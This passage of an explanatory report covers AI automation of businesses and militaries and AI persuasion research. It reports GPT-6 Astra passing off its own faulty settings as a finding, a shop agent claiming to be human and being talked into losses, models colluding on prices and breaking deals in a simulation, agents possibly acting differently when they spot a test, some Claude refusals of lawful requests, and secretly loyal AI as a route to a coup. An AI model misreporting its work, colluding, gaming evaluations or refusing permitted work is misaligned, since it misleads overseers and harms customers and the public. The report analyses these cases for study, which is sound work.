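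To get closer to a real job, Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong found that the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

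Epoch has nonetheless partly automated chart-making and dropped it from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Jobs may disappear this way, one task at a time, leaving people the work that requires the most judgement.

Results are similar on AutomationBench, a test of routine business workflows. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%, up from 31.4% for Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%. AI systems that got only about half of a department's procedures right would need a lot of supervision.

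### What happened when AI ran a shop?

Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, have tried the harder steps with real money. In early 2025, they let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad as the till (*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business*, 2026). The model, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

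Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling them cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It failed because it gave in to people who wanted a bargain and lost track of its own situation, not because it lacked knowledge about retail, since any chatbot could have explained that a shop must charge more than it pays.

The shop became profitable in the second phase of *Project Vend*. Anthropic's follow-up report (2025) describes newer models, better tools, including a customer database, and a rule that Claudius had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline, but the chief executive approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It was a poor check on Claudius because the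 two AIs had much the same weaknesses.

Claudius still had problems with law and manipulation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It was ready to agree on a price for a future delivery of onions until somebody pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. It also offered an employee work as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Each time, a person stepped in before the shop broke the law, a safeguard that a firm with no employees would lack.

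By the standard set out at the start of this report, the second phase demonstrated an automated company, though a very small one. People still did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar shops at other companies, where AI agents make all the business decisions but Andon Labs restocks the machines for a fee when an agent asks. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had moved on to a third experiment, a marketplace.

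Andon Labs can't tell from an office shop whether one model is better than another, because trading varies from month to month. It can compare models in Vending-Bench, a simulation it released before installing real machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, haggles with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and deals with lost deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

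In a version published in August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). That is 18% of the human estimate, but competition lowers profits, so the comparison probably understates the model's ability.

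The models started to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. An agreement between real firms on minimum prices is a crime in the United States. A score that counts only money rewards an AI for breaking the law when doing so is profitable, and an owner who judges the AI only by its profits would create the same incentive.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a simulation. To address this, Andon Labs copies the state of a real business into a simulation and tests the agent there, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Agents running real businesses have had mixed results. Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, which then replaced it with one of OpenAI's GPT models.

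The café is probably the closest of these cases to first use, because its customers are members of the public who just want coffee. But Andon Labs runs the café to learn about AI and doesn't depend on it, since the company can absorb a loss that would ruin a family business.

Ordinary users can now at least try to have AI start a business for them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, asked Fable 5.2 to start one that would earn him $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on his site One Useful Thing, that the model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to find park and water projects that had not yet gone out to bid, and produced the first issues, a price list and a marketing plan. Mollick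 wrote this around the model's launch, too early to know whether anyone would pay for the newsletter.

No independent party has verified the results of any of these businesses. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, Andon Labs builds its reputation on such experiments, and ZenML's report on the café relies on Andon Labs' own statements. Their reports are more credible because they include embarrassing failures. Still, a claim that AI runs a firm should come with audited accounts and a record of every decision a person made, because a few timely human corrections can turn a loss into a profit.

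### Why do the gains shrink on the way to company results?

Most firms use AI to help their staff, and the benefits look smaller on measures closer to profits. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that AI led 802 software developers to make 2.09 times as many code changes. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

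The waiting-time formula from earlier can explain the gap between activity and releases. If coding goes 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) and everything else takes the same time, releases rise by 30% when coding makes up a little over a third of the work. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it. Some of the extra code may also be of little use, or belong to projects that are later abandoned. Downloads are even harder to increase, because faster coding doesn't give users more time to try new programs.

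The effect on profits has lagged behind adoption. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

These sources are not equally reliable. The Remote Labor Index is a controlled test: every model gets the same projects, and evaluators judge the work itself. Counts of code changes and releases record what developers produced. McKinsey's figures come from managers' own reports, and few managers can know what their profits would have been without AI. The question about "any effect" also groups a company that gained 0.1% with one that gained 10%, so the share of companies reporting an effect could stay flat while the gains grew. None of the three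 studies randomly assigned some firms to use AI and others to go without it, which would be the best way to measure its effect on a whole company.

AI can save firms money even if their profits stay flat. If every competitor buys the same model, they may pass the savings on to customers through lower prices.

More importantly, all of these figures describe firms in which people still do most of the deciding and checking, which one would expect to limit the gains. In Jones's model, the possible speed-up rises steeply once machines do nearly all the tasks, which suggests that automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first few. The figures are therefore good evidence that helping staff work faster won't transform a company, but weak evidence about a company with hardly any staff.

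A new firm built around AI agents can also leave out the meetings and approvals that an established corporation would have to remove. The first automated companies are therefore more likely to be small start-ups than converted corporations.

### Does broad automation come before automated research?

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will take over much ordinary work before it takes over research. In 2025, writers at Epoch AI argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating work in general. Research and development makes up only about 3% of the American economy, so even very valuable AI research assistants would have a much smaller market than AI that can do accounts, customer service and design.

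Those who expect an intelligence explosion think AI research will be automated before other work. AI companies can use a new model as soon as it is ready, without persuading anyone else to adopt it. Much of the work is coding and quick experiments on computers. Only a handful of companies would have to reorganise, whereas broad automation would require millions of companies to do so.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about where the value lies and the second is mainly about what happens soonest. AI could automate its own research in 2028, and nearly all the revenue from AI in the 2030s could still come from ordinary work.

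The order would matter a great deal to everyone else, as Forethought illustrates with two imagined paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, so governments face superintelligent AI with institutions much like today's. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first spread through many industries. Many people lose their jobs, but society learns by trial and error how to manage the agents before an intelligence explosion begins.

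Forethought doubts the silent path. It argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so AI just short of superintelligence should already be able to change a good deal, and that today's systems seem close to that point. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 tasks from American jobs. If AI advanced in sudden jumps, it would go from useless to excellent on a narrow group of tasks at a time. They found little sign of this, and AI improved gradually across most tasks at once. But these were text tasks that a language model could attempt. Steady progress on tasks can also still change firms suddenly, when AI becomes good enough at the last task that required a person.

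The evidence from inside AI companies favours the other side. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Ordinary businesses have seen nothing comparable, and most still report that AI has had no effect on profits. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has been too slow to admit what its speedup means. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he criticises the company for deciding that its newest model had not crossed its second threshold for autonomous AI, just days after METR published its estimate.

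The main question is whether AI research needs a narrower set of abilities than other work. If coding and quick experiments are enough, AI companies could automate it while their models were still bad at running shops. If it depends on judging which ideas are worth pursuing, the weakness that makes models bad at running shops would also hold back research. In the safety report that Mowshowitz reviews, Anthropic finds "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, which tends to overestimate how new an idea is. GPT-6 Astra similarly mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery.

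A shop, on the other hand, can make money with ordinary judgement and no original ideas, as long as its manager keeps track of costs and turns down bad deals. Small automated companies could therefore come before fully automated AI research, even if most firms still have employees when that research is automated. The two are also linked financially, because AI companies pay for much of their computing power with revenue from customers who use AI for ordinary work.

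### Who owns the firm, signs for it and gets sued?

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, so an AI does not need legal rights of its own to run one. But the law usually requires a human somewhere in charge. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. Britain requires at least one human director. Banks also have to identify the people who own or control a company before they open an account for it.

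Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that a gap in American law could let a computer program control a company with no human members. The founder of a limited liability company would write an agreement requiring it to follow the program's decisions, and then leave. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. The model law that many states follow also dissolves such a company after 90 consecutive days without members.

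An automated company, as this report defines it, may still have human owners or signatories, so it doesn't need Bayern's gap. The law is therefore unlikely to prevent such companies from existing. Its main effect is to keep somebody liable. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

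Liability gives owners a reason to have a person approve decisions even when the AI is usually right. Suppose a manager who approves large decisions costs a firm $50,000 a year, and that without the manager there is a 1% chance each year that the AI causes a $4 million loss. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, so dismissing the manager saves the firm $10,000 a year on average. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $80,000, and dismissing the manager costs the firm $30,000 a year on average. Owners would need years of records to tell the two cases apart, and a new model every few months makes the old records less useful. Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, some of which harmed outside organisations, have given owners more reason to keep human approval for payments, contracts and access to other people's systems.

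Limited liability, however, makes it less risky for owners to let AI act without human approval, because they normally lose no more than they have put into the company. Somebody who puts $5,000 into an AI-run firm risks only that amount, even if the firm does $4 million of damage, and the victims bear the rest. Small firms with little to lose will therefore probably be the first to remove human approval, unless lawmakers require them to carry insurance.

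Larger firms are more likely to remove human approval in stages, starting with small refunds and routine orders. If a company makes 10,000 decisions a year and a person approves only the 50 largest, AI makes the other 99.5%, though that person may still control most of the money.

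## How soon could militaries be automated?

An army does a lot of office work, which AI could take over much as it could in a company. But an army also has to move fuel, repair vehicles and fight while an enemy tries to stop it. An automated military would therefore need large numbers of machines, and software that still works when the enemy interferes with it.

### Which parts could AI take over first?

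The table divides a military into seven parts and gives a rough stage for each at the end of 2026. The stages are judgements based on public information, and secret programmes may be further along.

| Part | Main limit | What AI does now | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Software | Sorts images and messages, and suggests targets | First use, and spreading |
| Planning | Software | Drafts and compares plans | Demonstration |
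| Cyber operations | Software and permission | Completes simulated attacks | Demonstration |
| Logistics | Hardware, except for scheduling | Organises maintenance and supplies | First use for scheduling only |
| Single weapons | Software, since small drones are cheap | Steers the last stretch of an attack | First use |
| Groups of drones | Software and communications | Coordinates many drones in tests | Demonstration |
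| Command | Reliability and permission | Advises | Not yet demonstrated |

Militaries began automating intelligence analysis first because it mostly involves interpreting images, recordings and text. Planning is also desk work, but a plan is harder to check. An analyst can look at a photograph again to see whether it shows a tank, but a commander may not discover that a plan was bad until the battle.

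Cyber operations need no factories. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026 an AI model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a model did so in 6 of 10. With so few runs, two equally good models would produce a rise at least this large by chance nearly one time in five. The rise matters less than the fact that AI can now complete the whole attack. A real opponent would watch for intruders and change its defences, so these results don't show that AI could run a cyber campaign in a war.

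Militaries already use AI to help organise equipment maintenance and supply lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People still have to do the physical work, such as changing engines and loading trucks.

### Choosing targets

American exercises give the clearest sign of how much analysis AI can take over. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described a team of about 20 people that used AI-assisted software to match the output of a targeting team of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

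Armies now use AI to help select targets in combat. Journalists have reported that Israel used two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to list suspected fighters and other targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) points out that these systems support target selection and are not themselves autonomous weapons. American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, which cites The Washington Post.

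A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Careful checking is still possible at that pace, because seven people on duty around the clock could spend about ten minutes on each target. But armies may not assign enough people, and the people they assign may not feel free to disagree with the software.

Checking is essential because even an accurate system suggests many wrong targets when real ones are rare. Say a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It finds 99 of the military vehicles but also flags 99 civilian ones, so half of its suggested targets are wrong.

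### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In most attacks, a pilot steers the drone by radio and watches through its camera. Jamming can cut the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is close to the enemy's jamming equipment and flying too low for a good signal.

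With autonomous final guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An attacker would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Her report relies heavily on interviews, so the true gain may be smaller. Both sides also avoid radio jamming without autonomy, by flying drones on fibre-optic cables.

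These drones are only partly autonomous, because with final guidance a person still selects the target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user of a fully autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. Such weapons don't have to use AI. Since the 1980s, some warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot.

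Campaigners say drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, but there has been no widespread rollout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Outsiders often can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target, because a video of the strike looks the same either way.

Getting drones to work together is harder. If ten drones each choose one of ten targets at random, they will attack only six or seven on average, because some will choose the same target. To attack all ten, they have to share information while an enemy jams their radios, or follow rules that work without communication. Drones that coordinate themselves would need far fewer people. A thousand drones flown by remote control need a thousand pilots, but if one person can supervise 200 drones, five people are enough. In January 2026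 Chinese state television showed a test with roughly that ratio, but the broadcaster has an incentive to show the best run, and the drones may perform worse in combat.

### American and Chinese programmes

American drone programmes have fallen behind schedule despite money and political support. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. By the deadline the Pentagon had delivered hundreds, according to press reports. In December 2025 the Pentagon started a new programme, worth about $1 billion, to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. By comparison, Ukraine had planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025.

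On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial capability. Congress has to authorise the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law is ready. Initial capability means that the headquarters can start work, so the date is weak evidence of when machines will do most of the fighting.

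Less is public about China's programmes, but they also run late. In May 2025, Chinese state media said that Jiu Tian, a large uncrewed aircraft built to release up to 100 smaller drones, would fly by the end of June. It first flew in December.

### How fast could factories build a machine army?

Single-use drones are cheap, but an army can use thousands a day, so how soon machines can replace a human force depends on production as well as software. The industrial explosion that Forethought's researchers expect would speed up production enormously. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides this explosion into three phases.

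1. **AI directs human labour.** Workers still do the physical jobs, but AI plans the factory and tells them what to do, perhaps through headsets. This needs no new robots.
2. **Production reproduces itself.** Robots and automated factories make more robots and factories with little or no human work. Growth no longer depends on how many workers there are.
3. **Atomically precise manufacturing.** Machines build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly where they belong. Nobody can do this today except in very limited ways, so it is by far the most speculative phase.

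Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-sustaining growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is Trammell's point that duplicate factories are useful but duplicate discoveries are not. Growth would still run into limits on energy, land and ores. They discuss output doubling as often as every week, which would require technology far beyond today's.

The doubling time of production greatly affects how long it takes to build a large number of robots. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and production doubles annually. They will have made a million after about seven years and 100 million after about thirteen. If production doubles every three months instead, they will reach a million in a little over two years and 100 million in under four.

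Even a modest lead in production could decide a war. In a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it, so a force's strength rises with the square of its size. If 2,000 armed drones fight 1,000 equally good ones until one side is destroyed, the larger side loses only about 270. The model assumes that every drone can find and fire at an enemy, which is rarely true, but it explains why strategists worry so much about a lead in production.

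Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Output doubles in 30 years at an ordinary growth rate of 2.3% a year. But a country can also double its output by building more of the same factories, which gives it twice as many weapons without improving them. A country that falls behind could still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons.

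They also argue that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in the industrial explosion, and could lead it even after losing the race to build the most capable AI. Such governments can more easily move workers, take land and override local objections to mines and power plants. If this argument is right, the country with the best AI researchers may not be the first with an automated military.

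### Can production do without people?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, covers the second phase. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, discuss when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that if every human died, AI systems could maintain their power plants, mines and factories and keep growing in number. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, and he puts the chance within twenty years below 10%.

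Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, so many robots could use better software. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body also lasts for decades and heals small injuries, while a robot with a worn-out elbow motor has to go back to the factory.

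Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown, but its robots are still uncommon, even though he knows of no breakthrough they lacked. He expects that even with a good prototype, producing 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. Production that started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually would take about that long. Cotra could reach an earlier date if production doubled faster, or if AI found a route that doesn't depend on humanoid robots, such as tiny self-copying machines based on biology.

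Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that more intelligent AI could also learn by trial and error.

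Cotra's argument depends on large gains in general intelligence that nobody has yet seen, while Lee reasons from robots whose software was much weaker than what AI may soon supply. Lee's view seems better supported for the last few per cent of physical work, like repairing a cable in a crawl space, because these jobs are so varied and arise in so many places.

An automated military doesn't require that last few per cent, because the definition used here still allows people to mine the ore, build the drones and do some of the repairs. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society through humans with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, although it would need tens of millions of these people. His point about repairs hardly applies to drones that fly only once. Support could be the last part to be automated, with people still doing most of the maintenance after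 machines have taken over most of the fighting.

### What speeds adoption up, and what slows it down?

Rivalry is the strongest reason to expect militaries to automate quickly. If one side's drones react in a second and the other side's wait ten seconds for a person to approve each shot, the slower side may lose before anyone approves a shot. The US military revised its rules for choosing targets in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revised rules describe a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They also say that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

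Secrecy strengthens the rivalry because a government that can't see its opponent's programme tends to assume the worst. Secrecy also lets an army adopt a system without public debate. The public learned of the new targeting rules only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

Armies also face no market test, so a government can pay for an automated system for decades even if the same spending would bankrupt a company. This helps projects begin, but in peacetime a bad system can survive for years without anyone noticing its flaws. Countries at war get feedback much sooner, and other countries can learn from the war in Ukraine. British companies, for example, plan to use its battlefield data to develop AI-powered drones, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

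The most serious obstacle is reliability under attack. A business AI mostly deals with customers who behave as they did last year, whereas a military AI faces an enemy that deliberately changes how its vehicles look, feeds false signals to sensors and searches for inputs that fool the software. Human soldiers rarely all make the same mistake at once, but a fault can affect every copy of a model, so an opponent who discovers a trick may defeat a thousand drones with it.

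Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that troops have to be very careful about how they use AI in lethal operations, Broadband Breakfast reports. The Pentagon says its AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own, and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. This statement describes current practice, while the revised doctrine is about the future, so they can both be true.

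These pressures will probably lead some militaries to automate sooner than others. A country fighting for survival will accept unreliable machines if it is short of soldiers, and it already has the factories and data to improve them. It could depend on a mostly automated force within a few years of parity, perhaps in the early 2030s, though people would still do much of the support work. A large peacetime military will probably take longer because it has less reason to hurry and more procurement rules to follow. These dates are guesses, and a faster industrial explosion or a major war would bring them forward.

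### Would the law stop it?

Existing law restricts how armies use autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. The main American rule, a Pentagon directive that the Biden administration reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so a commander might satisfy it by approving every shot, or an area in which a weapon may search for and attack targets for an hour.

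In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Officials were still revising it in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Congress was also working on its own rules. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

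International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Governments negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 government experts agreed on elements for rules, but only after the United States and Russia secured several deletions. The deleted passages would have required autonomous systems to behave predictably and reliably, and would have required a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Adevărul reports that the two delegations pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day, and that smaller delegations couldn't keep up.

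The full conference ended on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules, but any member can block a decision. The members agreed instead to work out an instrument within two years. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), government experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

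A treaty is therefore unlikely before 2028, and the countries with the most advanced weapons may not join. Treaties can still influence behaviour. Glavcom reports that Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the Red Cross, cites the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines as examples. But autonomy is harder to inspect than a stockpile of mines, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight.

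### When a supplier refuses

A company that makes the software can also try to limit its use. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop these limits, while Hegseth insisted that suppliers accept any lawful use. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let it bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work.

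The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant under the law at issue (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

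Anthropic said that current models are not dependable enough to select and attack targets without a person, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The Pentagon had a different concern about reliability, which was that Claude might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. Claude had already refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, though Anthropic later fixed those problems.

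The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic didn't keep Claude out of war. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the military had reportedly used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and to identify targets in Iran. The dispute is also unlikely to delay automated weapons by much, as long as other companies will supply the software. A refusal by every leading developer would be a much bigger obstacle, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives them more reason not to refuse.

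### Control could be concentrated before the army is automated

A mostly automated army would be dangerous at home as well as abroad. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the domestic risk in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Rulers now depend on other people to stay in power, including soldiers who can refuse an order. In August 1991, for example, a coup collapsed after elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If machines replace those soldiers, a small group may no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

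Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI would make a coup easier. Leaders could build AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could give AI a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, for instance while training the model that runs a country's drones. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses top experts in strategy, weapons development and cyber attacks. The researchers think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that even established democracies are at risk.

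A coup could succeed before a military is fully automated, because it needs only enough force to take the capital and discourage everyone else from intervening, which may be a small fraction of an army. AI would also reduce the number of people who have to keep the plot secret. If 1,000 people are involved and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. With 50 people, it is about 60%.

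The remaining human units could still fight back, and rival commanders might have drones of their own. The outcome depends largely on who controls the first automated units and whether anyone else can switch them off. AI that refuses illegal orders could replace some of the protection that soldiers provide today. But somebody has to decide which orders it should refuse, and the Anthropic case shows that the Pentagon does not want a supplier to make that choice. If the government makes it alone, the AI may obey the people it was supposed to restrain. Governments could require several independent bodies to approve the model's rules and inspect its training, but they would have to do so before the first units enter service.

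## Is AI persuasion already superhuman?

Unlike an automated army, an AI that persuades people doesn't need factories. In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have some very strange results. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post.

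Altman didn't define superhuman persuasion, and the phrase can mean at least three things. AI might change minds more than an ordinary person does in a short exchange. It might beat the best human persuaders under the same conditions, which is the standard used here. Or it might be able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. By late 2026, experiments had shown that AI can beat ordinary people, and that it can beat experts in typed conversation, but nobody had shown that it can persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

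### Against ordinary people

Early experiments gave mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a person without them. Against GPT-4 without the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

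*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success, since people may persuade badly if they have no reason to try. In the main experiment, some of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a person or Claude tried to steer them by chat towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones, perhaps because nearly everyone accepted good advice from either source.

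*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude chatbots with videos, including real campaign advertisements, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, the chatbots changed opinions about as much as the videos did.

### Against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, is the most demanding test. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether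 the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale. An 8-point shift may come from many people moving a little, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
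|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

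All five leads are too large to be due to chance. The humans had some advantages. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves, and the top four persuaders in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, the best debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

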